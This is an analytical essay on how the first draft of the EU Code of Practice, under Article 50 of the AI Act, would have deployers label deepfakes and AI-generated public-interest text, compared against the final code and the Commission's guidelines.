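# Deployer labelling of deepfakes and AI text in the first draft of the EU Code of Practice

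## What the law requires of deployers and where the first draft fits

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is a voluntary set of rules for marking and labelling images, sound, video and text made with AI. Six independent experts wrote it at the European Commission's invitation to help organisations comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. The first draft appeared on 17 December 2025. Its Section 1 covered the companies that build generative AI systems. Section 2 covered the broadcasters, advertisers, publishers, public bodies and others that use these systems in their work, and proposed how they should label deepfakes and AI-written text on public matters.

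The code creates no duties beyond those in the Act, according to the European Commission's June 2026 Q&A, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. An assessment of the draft's proposals therefore has to start with the Act.

### Two duties and a deadline

Under Article 50(4), an organisation that uses AI to make or alter an image, recording or video that amounts to a deepfake must disclose that the content was artificially generated or manipulated. An organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must make the same disclosure. Deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or similar works need only a lighter disclosure, and text needs none if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

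Neither duty applies where the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), its non-binding interpretation of Article 50, give the example of an AI-generated police warning about a terrorist threat, posted on social media without human review.

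Article 50(5) requires the disclosure to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach people at the latest when they are first exposed to the content. The European Commission counts first exposure separately for each person, so a label that only the earliest viewers saw does not cover later viewers. If people are likely to join a video halfway through, a notice at the start is not enough, and the deployer should repeat it later where possible. A line in the terms of use does not meet the requirement, nor does a notice under several layers of menus. An invisible watermark also falls short, because people cannot perceive it without special software.

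### Deployers, providers and private users

Suppose a broadcaster uses a software company's video generator to create a realistic crowd scene for a news report. The software company is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. Article 50(2) requires it to make the output detectable by machines, for instance through metadata or a watermark. The broadcaster is the deployer because it decided to use the generator and for what purpose. It must give viewers a label they can see. One party's compliance does not relieve the other of its duty, and a broadcaster that built its own generator would have both duties.

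The European Commission considers whoever has authority over the use of an AI system to be its deployer, even without technical control. An animator or journalist who works under an employer's instructions is not a separate deployer, and an organisation that hires freelancers remains responsible for what they make on its behalf. A company that orders an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. A firm outside the EU comes under the labelling duty if it foresees that its deepfake will reach people in the Union, and posting it on the open internet can be enough.

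Platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's content are not deployers. The Commission can only encourage them to keep existing labels, although other laws may require more. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video among the measures that the largest platforms may take against systemic risks.

The Act also exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. Regular economic benefit makes an activity professional, so a freelance video maker is a deployer while a student who has AI write an essay is not. The European Commission also treats individuals as exempt when they make deepfakes and spread them on social media in a personal capacity. This leaves a large gap, because such a clip may reach as many people as anything a broadcaster publishes, yet Article 50(4) does not require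 its maker to label it. Viewers then have only the provider's machine-readable marking, which helps only if they or the platform check for it.

### What counts as a deepfake

Under Article 3(60) of the Act, a deepfake is image, audio or video content, made or altered with AI, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and "would falsely appear to ...". The European Commission divides this definition into four tests, all of which the content must meet.

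To meet the resemblance test, content must be highly similar to its subject, but it need not be an exact copy. The deployer assesses the similarity by comparing distinctive features.

The Commission reads the word "existing" in the definition of a deepfake broadly, to cover any subject that exists, can plausibly exist or could plausibly have existed. A photorealistic face that belongs to nobody can therefore be a deepfake. The reading excludes scenes that defy nature and have no potential to mislead, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower or mice debating cheese in an advertisement. The argument for this reading is that the rule is meant to prevent deception, and an invented witness can deceive an audience as well as a copied one can. However, an "existing" person would ordinarily mean someone who exists, so a deployer facing a fine over a wholly invented person would have an arguable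 defence. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the point with authority.

The list of subjects a deepfake can depict covers almost anything. "Objects" includes buildings and consumer goods, "entities" means animals and other living things, and "events" covers any realistic scene. A product photograph can count as a deepfake if AI has made the product look better than it really does.

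Most hard cases depend on whether content creates a false appearance. The European Commission distinguishes authenticity (where content comes from and how it was made) from truthfulness (whether it is factually correct). In one of its examples, a newspaper creates a deepfake when it clones the voices of its regular podcast presenters and uses the clones to discuss the news with a guest. On this reading, the podcast would be a deepfake even if every fact in it were correct, because the presenters never spoke. Cloned voices for characters in an audiobook or game are not deepfakes, provided that nobody is deceived about who is narrating.

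Intent does not affect whether content counts as a deepfake. The Commission's list of deepfakes includes a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates staff on the year's results. The audience matters a great deal. Content may count as a deepfake if children or older people will foreseeably see it and would take it for real, even if an average viewer would not.

Context can also exclude content from the definition. Film audiences expect artificial scenery, so footage of real actors in front of an AI-generated prairie is not a deepfake, but footage of a digitally de-aged actor is. Noise reduction, colour correction or the removal of a passer-by will usually be too minor to count, but substantial changes to the background of a news photograph may well count. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026)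 identifies the weight given to audience expectations as a change the Commission made after consulting on a draft of the guidelines in May 2026.

None of this was available to readers of the first draft. In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the chairs and vice-chairs (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) left the scope of the key definitions and exceptions to the guidelines, which the Commission was writing in parallel. They asked signatories only to set up internal processes for applying the definition consistently, with human oversight alongside any automation. This division was sound, since a voluntary code cannot fix the meaning of a statute, but it was awkward for organisations, which had to comment on labelling rules without knowing how much of their output the rules would cover. The final guidelines came out on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before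 the duties began to apply.

### How the draft came about

The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees much of the Act, organised the work in two groups. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group on providers, and Anja Bechmann chaired the group on deployers, with Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan as vice-chairs. They drew on 187 written submissions to a public consultation and on three workshops, held on 17 and 18 November 2025, and published the draft a month later.

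The chairs, Bontcheva and colleagues, described the first draft as "high-level and broad" and said they had lacked time to develop detailed proposals on every issue. They asked for evidence on how well people recognise AI content with and without labels, and for technical help with audio-only labelling and a system for flagging missing labels. Participants had until 23 January 2026 to respond.

Section 2 contained five commitments. Signatories would:

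1. disclose the origin of content with a common icon and a shared two-level taxonomy;
2. document their labelling practice, train staff, and give outsiders a confidential way to report missing or wrong labels, which the signatory would then correct without undue delay;
3. make the labels accessible to people with disabilities, for example through screen-reader text and audio cues;
4. identify deepfakes and label them by rules specific to each medium;
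5. apply separate rules to AI-generated or manipulated text on matters of public interest.

The second commitment went beyond Article 50(4), which requires disclosure but does not mention training courses or reporting channels. The justification is that an organisation that keeps records of how it labels can show an inspector that a missing label was a mistake rather than its policy.

### What a signature proves

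Bontcheva and colleagues state in the draft's objectives that adherence to the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could therefore follow every measure and still have to answer to an authority that found a disclosure inadequate.

The code had no official standing at that stage. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers* reported that the second draft was published on 5 March 2026. The final code followed on 10 June. The law firm MLGTS (2026) reported that the Commission issued an opinion on 8 July that the code was adequate for Article 50(2), (4) and (5), and that the AI Board, which brings together the member states, endorsed it the next day. If the Commission had found the code inadequate, it could have imposed common rules on every provider and deployer through a binding act.

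An adequacy finding gives signatories practical benefits. The European Commission has committed that it and the national authorities will focus on whether signatories have carried out the code's measures, and authorities may count those efforts in a signatory's favour when setting fines. A signatory that opts out of a section loses these benefits for that section. Non-signatories must show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information. On its general page about the code, the Commission adds that different national authorities will assess these alternatives individually, which matters to publishers and advertisers active in several countries.

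Faegre Drinker stress that signing the code is not a safe harbour, because national authorities can still investigate what a signatory does in practice. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two.

Deployers had to label content from 2 August 2026, with no grace period. An amendment to the Act gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marking to systems already on the market, and that transition has now ended. For those four months, a deployer could have to label a video visibly even though the provider of the system that generated it did not yet have to mark it. The exemption for older material depends on the date of publication for text but the date of generation for deepfakes, so a deepfake made in July 2026 needs no label even if it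 first appears in October.

### Who has signed, and who has enforced

By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the deployer section and 103 the provider section, according to the list kept by the European Commission (2026). The list has 266 different signatories in all, so 56 had signed both sections. About 190 organisations had joined by the end of July, so growth since the duties took effect has been steady but modest.

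Advertising and communications firms are prominent among the deployers that have signed, including Dentsu and seven McCann offices in south-eastern Europe. Lufthansa, Iberdrola, Bulgari and Getty Images have also signed, as have some public institutions, among them the European Court of Auditors and the National Bank of Romania. News organisations are few and unevenly spread. They include Lithuanian outlets such as Delfi, 15min and Lrytas and a cluster of Greek news sites, but no public-service broadcaster and none of the large international news agencies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have signed only as providers. Not signing is not a breach, and a newsroom whose editors review all AI-written text may see little to gain from it. Still, many of the organisations whose deepfake and text labels the public would see most often have not yet committed to the code's labelling practice.

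No published decision against a deployer under Article 50(4) had surfaced by early December 2026. Enforcement falls mainly to national market surveillance authorities, which police product rules. The AI Office can act on deepfake and text labels only where the deployer also provides both the system and the underlying model. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission acknowledged that effective enforcement depends on member states properly designating and resourcing their authorities. The complaint tool launched with that announcement is for infringements by providers, so a viewer who spots an unlabelled deepfake will generally have to find the right national office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that member states compared their experience of market surveillance at an AI Board meeting on 18 November, but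 the enforcement news in that issue concerned safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The closest thing to a test case arose under data protection law, when Italy's data protection authority acted against a company in the Mediaset group over deepfakes of the journalist Enrico Mentana in the satirical television programme *Striscia la Notizia*. The company argued, among other things, that the AI Act's disclosure duty would bind it only from 2 August 2026. According to PPC Land's *Mediaset faces 30 day deadline after Italy bans Mentana deepfakes*, the authority did not rule on that argument. It found the conduct unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, and banned further use of the complainant's data in this way, but did not impose a fine. A label would not necessarily have changed the outcome, since compliance with Article 50 does not make a deepfake lawful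 under data protection rules.

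## The common icon and the two categories of AI content

Under the first of the draft's five commitments for deployers, a signatory would sort each deepfake or public-interest text into one of two categories and label it with an icon that showed the category. Bontcheva and colleagues wanted people across the EU to learn a single sign that would show them whether AI had made a whole item or only altered part of it.

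### Fully AI-generated and AI-assisted content

Measure 1.1 of the draft defined "fully AI-generated" content as material that an AI system produces autonomously, with no authentic human-made content. The examples were images, video and audio made from prompts, and AI-written articles or books on public matters, including political texts meant to persuade. "AI-assisted" content mixed human and AI work. For images, audio and video, this category covered AI changes that affect meaning, factual accuracy, emotional tone or anything else that may falsely appear authentic. For text, it covered content that the AI system substantially affects.

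Most of the listed examples were AI-assisted content. They included removing objects, replacing a face or voice, applying beauty filters that change someone's apparent age, and using AI to summarise human-written text. The drafters also listed small edits with large effects, such as removing noise in a way that makes an interviewee seem to be in a different place.

Suppose a magazine has three pictures of a street. An AI system generated the first from a prompt, so it is fully AI-generated. The second is a real photograph, but an editor used an AI tool to remove a person from it. It is AI-assisted because object removal is on the list. The third is a real photograph with AI-corrected colours, and it normally needs no label because the correction does not change its meaning.

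Small changes to the facts can alter the last two answers. Removing a minister from a picture of a meeting changes its meaning far more than removing a stranger from a picture of a shopfront. The draft's list did not separate these cases, whereas the Commission's later guidelines treat the removal of a passer-by as usually too minor to create a deepfake. The draft also named colour adjustments to skin tone as an example of a change in contextual meaning. An editor therefore has to judge what the edit does to the picture, because the choice of tool does not settle the question.

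The draft was also unclear about the purpose of the categories, presenting them both as a guide to which content needs a label and as a way to classify content that already needs one. On the first reading, every use of AI to remove an object from an image might need a label. On the second, only a removal that produced a deepfake would need one, and the category would just determine the label's wording. A picture desk that makes hundreds of small edits a week would label far more under the first reading.

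I would expect most trouble, though, from the drafters' description of the categories as showing "different degrees of deceitful content".

The categories are based on how much of an item AI produced, not on how badly it deceives. A genuine recording of a politician in which AI replaced one sentence is AI-assisted, while an invented view of an ordinary street is fully AI-generated. The recording gets the milder-sounding label even though it could do much more harm.

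Even specialists disagree about where mixed content belongs. In their social media audit *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) classified posts as fully generated or manipulated, partially generated or manipulated, showing no signs of either, or unclear. Three researchers agreed on 74% of the first 50 posts, and pairs of them agreed on 83% of the rest. They found the boundary of a deepfake highly subjective, particularly for mixed content and videos with several segments. A deployer knows how it made an item, but it still has to judge whether an edit changed the meaning.

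### The interim icon and its interactive successor

Measure 1.2 required signatories to apply a common icon, which did not yet exist. In the meantime they could use an interim icon made of a two-letter abbreviation for artificial intelligence: AI, or a translation such as KI or IA. The icon had to:

- be clearly visible at first exposure;
- sit in a position suited to the format and context;
- leave the enjoyment of artistic, satirical or fictional works undisturbed;
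- show which of the two categories applied.

Two letters alone cannot show which category content belongs to, and Appendix 1 included sample icons that addressed this in several ways. One, which the drafters generated with the free version of ChatGPT, used two colours to distinguish fully automated from AI-assisted content. A design by the studio Artifact combined colours with letters, using "AI-H" for work with human involvement. The appendix also showed a round "AI" badge in the corner of a generated photograph and Adobe's Content Credentials icon, which can hold information about a file's history. Bontcheva and colleagues presented all of these only as illustrations.

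The permanent EU icon was to be interactive, so that viewers could click or hover over it to learn exactly what AI had generated or altered. This information would come from the provider's machine-readable marking. Under the draft's rules for providers, an editing tool would write a digitally signed record into the file's metadata, stating whether the operation was prompting, editing or generation. The deployer would publish the file with the icon, and the icon's software would read the record and display it.

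This chain breaks easily. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI-generated files to social media, downloaded them again, and found that the platforms had stripped most of the original provenance signals, except those that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could detect. A record of "editing" would also not show a viewer that someone's face had been changed. The final code reduced what providers have to supply. The European Commission requires metadata on whether content is AI-generated or manipulated, and only encourages more detailed metadata. An interactive icon will therefore often depend on what the deployer chooses to enter by hand.

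Commitment 3 added accessibility duties. Signatories would provide audio descriptions of visual labels, visual or tactile cues for audio-only content, and high-contrast icons that work with screen readers. They could assess their own labels against the applicable requirements or use a standardised icon that had already passed such an assessment. The colour-coded samples have an accessibility weakness, since a colour-blind person may be unable to tell the categories apart.

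The final code keeps more of the drafts' accessibility provisions than of their taxonomy. It names the European Accessibility Act and the Web Accessibility Directive as the relevant laws, mentions colour vision deficiencies, and suggests a vibration before deepfake audio plays. It omits the fixed contrast ratio proposed in the second draft and instead says labels should remain readable and recognisable.

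### From a required taxonomy to three optional icons

The second draft dropped the required categories. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) described the taxonomy as "completely removed" and called the new approach more flexible. Signatories could now use their own icon or label if it followed common rules on design and placement.

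In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained that where elements of the first draft went beyond the Act, they had made them voluntary. This reasoning fits the taxonomy, because Article 50(4) does not require a deployer to say whether AI generated the content or only altered it, or to what extent.

The legal case for deletion is stronger than the case from communication research. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, compiled evidence for the working group on disclosure. In one contribution, AlgoSoc argued that readers who see "AI generated" on a news headline assume full automation without human supervision and become sceptical of the headline. It recommended that labels explain what AI did, what data it used and what people did to make the content trustworthy, none of which a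 bare "AI" sign tells readers. In a companion paper, AlgoSoc warned that people may take the absence of a label as evidence of human authorship. It proposed a quality label covering the use of AI and the safeguards around it, to be tested with users before any launch.

In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues accepted part of this argument, acknowledging that research pointed to promising effects on trustworthiness from a label with a second, more detailed layer. They kept the layer voluntary because not every deployer would have access to the technology. They proposed a task force to develop it, and warned against overloading people with information.

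The distinction between generated and altered content returned in the final code, but as an option. The European Commission provides three free icons: a basic "AI", "AI GENERATED" and "AI MODIFIED". Signatories may design an equivalent label, but its main element must be the capital letters "AI". They may use the national abbreviation only where English would conflict with national language law, so KI and IA, previously normal variants, are now exceptions. This makes the label more uniform across countries but somewhat less clear to people who know the technology by another abbreviation.

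PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained* defines "AI GENERATED" as the icon for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting, and "AI MODIFIED" as the icon for existing human-made content that AI has partly altered. The invented street scene would take the "AI GENERATED" icon, and the photograph with a person removed would take "AI MODIFIED" if the removal made it a deepfake. Neither icon fits a generated street into which a designer pastes a photograph of a real car, because the picture contains a human-made element but did not begin as a human-made picture. The basic icon seems the safest choice there, perhaps with a few words of explanation.

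Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, objects that the new icon categories still leave the threshold for disclosure unresolved. Beauty filters, extended backgrounds and AI captions do not fit a simple division between real and fake, and Sekwenz argues for finer categories. These would describe such cases better, but would also give deployers more boundaries to argue about and viewers more signs to learn. The final code leaves this problem to the task force, in which participation is voluntary. The task force is to look for common ways to describe AI's role, and its agenda also includes the interactive layer and an audio-only icon.

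### The Commission's user tests

The three icons come from tests with users in several member states. According to the final code's annex, the tests covered how authentic people thought the content was and whether they noticed, recognised, understood and trusted the icon. All the designs scored highly on noticeability, but versions with a written label such as "modified" did significantly better on both noticeability and clarity. Respondents said explicit wording made the nature of the content less ambiguous.

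This result supports the first draft's idea of telling people how AI was involved, though it favours words over colours. It is hard to say how strong the support is, because the annex gives no sample size, list of countries or effect sizes, and does not state whether participants saw the icons in a moving social media feed or on a survey page, where people pay closer attention. The European Commission promised to publish the findings and methodology, but no published study had surfaced by early December 2026. Until one appears, outsiders cannot check whether the advantage of the written labels is large enough to matter in everyday use.

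### What labels do to belief

An icon that people notice may still mislead them about the unlabelled content around it. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this in Germany with a pre-registered survey experiment, with questions and analysis fixed in advance. Participants judged images in Instagram-style posts, some of which carried AI labels. The labels made AI-generated images seem less authentic, as intended, but they also made unlabelled images seem slightly more authentic. This increase was about one-fifth the size of the drop for labelled images.

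The more consistently honest organisations label their content, the more reason viewers may have to trust whatever carries no label. That added trust is harmless, and perhaps even deserved, for a genuine photograph, but it is a drawback of the labelling scheme when it extends to unlabelled deepfakes. The drawback matters because many deepfakes will stay unlabelled, since private individuals are exempt and those who intend to deceive will often ignore the duty.

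A larger study found that labels had side effects on the credibility of claims. Researchers at the German security institute CISPA, Ruhr University Bochum and a Max Planck Institute held focus groups and surveyed over 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. False claims seemed less credible with a labelled AI image than with an unlabelled one, as regulators hope. But true claims also lost credibility with a labelled image, and false claims illustrated with human-made pictures gained credibility when labels were in use. Participants seem to have treated a label about a picture's origin as evidence about the truth of the claim beside it. Labelling could therefore reduce trust in a charity that illustrates an accurate report with an AI image, and increase trust in someone who puts a false caption on a real photograph.

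Labels may also fail to undo a deepfake's influence on people who have seen the warning. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite work by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) on this effect in deepfake videos. Other works they cite as questioning the effectiveness of labels include a 2026 brief co-written by Bechmann, Botan and De Gregorio, the three experts who led the drafting of the deployer section. They also review studies in which engagement fell when posts carried AI labels. That drop gives advertisers and publishers a commercial reason to label no more than they must.

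People do revise their view of where an image came from when it is labelled, so these findings are not a good reason to abandon labels. They do suggest that a label about origin needs an explanation of what it doesn't cover, especially whether the accompanying claim is true. The final code encourages signatories to publish the meaning of their labels, but a page on a company's website will reach few of the people who see the icon in a feed.

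### Labels on social media

Many people will encounter deepfakes on platforms, where both uploaders and automatic systems apply labels. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms report their moderation decisions to an EU database. Sekwenz examined the database's entries for "synthetic media" from 25 September 2023 to 28 April 2026 and counted about 153 million. Platforms reported removing content in roughly 130 million of these entries and demoting it, which makes it less prominent, in about 19 million. They reported labelling it in only about 1.42 million, or just under 1%.

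That 1% is not the share of AI content that platforms label. Sekwenz points out that the database counts statements rather than separate items and depends on each platform's reporting practices, and that a restriction on synthetic content may have had another cause. Platforms may also apply labels without reporting them in the database. Facebook accounts for about 118 million of the entries, so the totals largely reflect one company's reporting. The period covered ended three months before the deployer duties began.

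Rijsbosch and colleagues audited what users see on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. At the end of August 2026, they collected 10,722 posts using 15 keywords related to public risks, such as "war", "flood" and "politician", and five related to AI. They then examined 500 posts by hand, applying the Commission's guidelines from the position of a viewer with limited digital skills.

The researchers identified 75 deepfakes, 43 of them from the risk-related searches. Only 14 of those 43, or 33%, had a platform label. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. With only 43 cases, sampling error alone means the true labelling rate could be anywhere from about one in five to just under one in two. The researchers also classified a post as generated only if it showed clear visual signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

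A separate test on 21 September used 17 realistic images and videos that the team had generated with ten AI tools, so their origin was certain. The team uploaded each file to whichever of the four platforms accepted its format. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Fifteen of the 17 files carried detectable provenance signals, so missing signals explain only a small part of the shortfall. An earlier test by the publication Indicator found a labelling rate of 14% on Instagram, which suggests progress, although the two tests used different AI tools.

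Neither figure measures compliance with Article 50(4), which does not bind private uploaders or platforms that only host content. The audit does show that users are far from having one familiar sign. Instagram displays "AI info" on some posts but puts "Likely made with AI" in the description of others, which users have to open. Only 60% of Instagram's AI labels were directly visible, compared with 82% on YouTube and all on TikTok and X. On some posts, the only disclosure within the image was a small Gemini logo, which means little to viewers who don't know that Gemini is Google's AI system.

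Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that guidance under the Digital Services Act could recommend the EU icons to platforms. The final code already encourages platforms that sign its deployer section to offer the icon, or an equivalent, when users upload content. This does not apply to Instagram's owner, Meta, which signed only as a provider.

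## Disclosure in video, images and audio, and the lighter rule for art and satire

The draft's fourth commitment covered where and when the icon should appear. Under Measure 4.1, signatories first had to determine whether an item was a deepfake and whether it formed part of an artistic, satirical or similar work. They also had to consider the intended audience and the channels used to reach it. Measure 4.2 set the standard placement rules for each medium, and Measure 4.3 set lighter rules for creative works.

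### Standard placement rules

| Medium | First draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Live video | Icon throughout where feasible, plus an opening disclaimer | Label at the start, at regular intervals where possible, and at least after interruptions |
| Recorded video | Opening disclaimer, icon throughout, or both; end credits only as an extra | Same as live video |
| Images | Icon in a fixed, visible place whenever anyone sees the image | Label embedded in the image, or an overlay that appears to be on it |
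| Audio under 30 seconds | One spoken disclaimer at the start | Spoken disclaimer at the start; no 30-second threshold |
| Longer audio | Spoken disclaimers at the start, in the middle and at the end | Spoken disclaimer at the start, reminders where appropriate, and at least after interruptions |
| Mixed media, such as an image with sound | Icon visible without any action by the user | No separate rule; the general principles apply |

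The first draft's disclosure rules differ by medium because people encounter each one differently. Viewers can join a live broadcast at any moment, so many would miss a disclaimer shown only at the start. People who play a recorded video usually see the beginning, so a disclaimer there could be enough. A still image has no beginning, so the draft required the icon to appear every time the image was shown, clear of any layers or backgrounds that might hide it.

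Audio is the hardest case because there may be no screen for an icon. The listener has to hear the disclosure, which takes time away from the programme. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore accepted a single disclaimer in short items and asked for repeated disclaimers in long ones. If the listener had a screen, such as a car display or a phone, the signatory also had to show the icon there.

### Gaps in the drafting

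The rule on end credits contains an obvious error. A disclaimer in the credits "always needs to be accompanied by one of the three previous measures", but the list has only two earlier options, the opening disclaimer and the continuous icon. The drafters may have deleted an option, or counted the online platform version of the continuous icon separately. The error does little harm because end credits alone are not enough in either case.

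The rule for online platforms was a more serious problem because it placed the continuous icon just outside the video frame, in the platform's interface. Anyone who downloaded the video and posted it elsewhere would copy the deepfake without the icon. A broadcaster that uploads to someone else's platform also has no control over the interface, so it could comply only if the platform offered a way to show the icon there.

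The opening disclaimer had a similar weakness, because a clip from the tenth minute of a video would not include it. The draft was also inconsistent, requiring at least three disclaimers in a 40-minute podcast but allowing just one in a recorded video of the same length.

The European Commission's final code requires signatories to embed the label in the content or use an equivalent, such as an overlay that viewers perceive as part of it. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) summarises this as embedding unless an interface overlay is possible. The code's condition is somewhat stricter than that, since the overlay must look as if it is on the content and signatories must make their best effort to allow for how the content will spread. An overlay disappears when someone downloads the file, so only an embedded label remains when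 the file is reposted.

Embedding the label works best for still images, because every copy carries it unless someone crops it out. This matters for picture agencies, which license the same image to many publishers. In its guidance *The transparency obligations of the AI Act take effect* (2026), their trade body, CEPIC, describes Article 50 as the most relevant part of the Act's transparency rules for its members. For video, the final code cites clips and screenshots as reasons for repeating the label, but a short clip can still miss the label if it falls between two appearances. Only a label on screen throughout would cover every clip, which the code encourages but does not require.

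The final code allows a spoken notice to accompany the visual label on a video or image, but not to replace it. It also says that a company showing a deepfake only to its own staff, for example in a training video, may put the notice in the user interface or the room, as long as employees learn of it before they watch.

### Two examples with a cloned voice

Suppose an agency clones a well-known actor's voice, with the actor's permission, for a 20-second radio advertisement. Listeners would believe the actor was speaking, so the advertisement is a deepfake despite the permission. Under the first draft, the advertisement would have to open with a sentence such as "This advert uses an AI-generated voice", which takes about three seconds, or 15% of the airtime. The agency would also have to show the icon on car radios that have a display.

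The final code still requires an opening disclaimer, in English or the language of the advertisement. It also permits a short sound (an "earcon") if the signatory does enough to teach the public what it means. A one-second sound would cost the advertiser less, but a single agency is unlikely to be able to teach a whole country to recognise it.

The draft allowed a single disclaimer only for audio "shorter than 30 seconds", so an advertisement of exactly 30 seconds, a common length in radio, apparently needed three. Those disclaimers would have filled nearly a third of the advertisement. The final code avoids this problem by dropping the threshold.

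Suppose a 40-minute podcast uses a clone of its presenter's voice throughout. The first draft required a disclaimer at the beginning, at "intermediate phases" and at the end, but did not set how far apart the intermediate ones should be. It also required an icon in the podcast app. Under the final code, the producer needs the opening disclaimer, reminders at regular intervals where appropriate and, at a minimum, a reminder after each interruption, such as an advertising break. The closing disclaimer is no longer required, which is sensible because listeners would hear it only after everything else.

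Excerpts can still omit the disclosure. If the producer inserted a short reminder every ten minutes, fewer than one in ten randomly chosen one-minute clips would contain a full reminder.

### The broadcasters' objection to repetition

European broadcasters opposed repeated labels in a letter of 17 June 2026, a week after the final code appeared and while the Commission was still finishing its guidelines. ACT's *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026) had eight signatories, including the Association of European Radios and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). They argued that Article 50(5) sets the latest moment for disclosure and does not create a continuous duty. They also wrote that repeating labels was particularly impractical in audio and risked disrupting the listening experience.

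They also feared that audiences would learn to ignore the labels. In the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), its lawyer Sophia Wistehube warned that ubiquitous warnings would lose their meaning where they mattered most. In *AI Act* (2026), VAUNET, the German private broadcasters' association, expected harm to professional media, especially radio.

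The Act does set a deadline, as the broadcasters say, but it applies separately to each person. If a driver tunes in ten minutes into a programme, the deadline for that driver falls at that point. This supports repeating the notice, though not displaying it permanently. In the final guidelines, the European Commission asks for repetition only where possible, so broadcasters do not have to label a whole programme continuously, but they did not get the single notice they wanted.

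### The lighter rule for creative works

Article 50(4) relaxes the disclosure duty for deepfakes in "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" works. The deployer must still disclose that the work contains a deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not hamper its display or enjoyment. Measure 4.3 of the first draft proposed these placements:

- **Live video:** an icon in a top or bottom corner at first exposure, or for at least five seconds with no further warnings.
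- **Recorded video:** an icon shown long enough to inform viewers at first exposure without significantly disturbing them.
- **Images:** an icon that may blend into the picture or its background if people can still make it out.
- **Audio:** an icon alone if there is a screen; otherwise an unobtrusive spoken notice, rhythmic cue or sound signal.
- **Mixed media:** an icon visible at first exposure without any action by the user.

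The five-second option is much weaker than the standard rule for live video, because someone who switches on a live comedy show a minute late would never see the icon. The wording is also confusing, because "or" separates a position on the screen from a duration. Read literally, it would let a signatory flash the icon in a corner for an instant, or show it anywhere for five seconds. The drafters probably meant five seconds in a corner. They also referred readers to Commitment 2 for the icon, although it was in Commitment 1.

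In *A Clear Lens on AI*, the law firm Bird & Bird asked whether film producers who use AI to make an actor look older could disclose this in the end credits or had to show the icon in the opening credits. Under the first draft, end credits would have been too late, because viewers had to be informed no later than their first exposure.

The final code makes the answer less clear because it keeps the first-exposure deadline but includes end credits among its examples of suitable places for the disclosure. The audience has already watched the altered actor by the time the credits appear, so a producer who relies on end credits alone takes a legal risk.

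The European Commission now allows better options than an icon over the film. For cinemas, exhibitions and discs, a notice may appear at the point of sale or entry, on a ticket or leaflet, or on the packaging. On websites and apps, the label may sit beside the video, image or audio player if people can notice it without clicking. These options avoid interrupting the work, but some people may miss the notice. If one person buys four cinema tickets online, the other three viewers may never see the notice on the sales page. A label beside the frame, like the first draft's platform icon, also does not stay with a reposted clip.

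### When a work is "evidently" creative

In the guidelines, the European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly and applies the standard rule if the audience might be unsure what kind of work it is seeing. It considers three factors: whether the work has a recognisable style or format, such as the exaggeration typical of satire; whether it appears in a place people associate with such works; and what the audience expects.

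If a satirical programme posts a clip on its own channel of a finance minister dressed as a game-show host and auctioning off hospitals, the style and setting make the joke plain, and the lighter rule should apply. The guidelines give a similar example, an altered image of a politician that clearly uses humour to criticise policy decisions. If the same programme posts a realistic clip of the minister calmly announcing hospital closures, it may intend the clip as satire, but the clip needs the standard label because viewers scrolling through a feed could take it for news.

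A digital replica of a dead actor in a feature film is a deepfake because it affects how the audience perceives an essential part of the film. But the lighter rule applies because a film in a cinema or on a streaming service is evidently a work of art or fiction. The Commission includes trailers in this example, even though they are also advertisements.

Documentaries are more difficult because they combine storytelling with factual claims. Suppose a director uses AI to recreate a private meeting between two real ministers. Viewers will treat the scene as evidence of what happened, however creative it is. Under the guidelines, a work that is both creative and informative is always treated as informative, so the recreated meeting needs the standard label. The Commission accepts that a documentary may be evidently creative in specific situations. Some AI imagery in factual programmes is also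 not a deepfake. For example, the Commission describes a science presenter in front of an AI-altered animation of retreating glaciers.

The priority for informative content protects viewers where a false scene could do the most harm. But if applied too broadly, it would exclude most political satire from the lighter rule, since satire often tells people something about real policies. The Commission's example of the politician suggests a narrower reading, under which the priority would apply if viewers will take the deepfake itself as information. A political message alone would not be enough.

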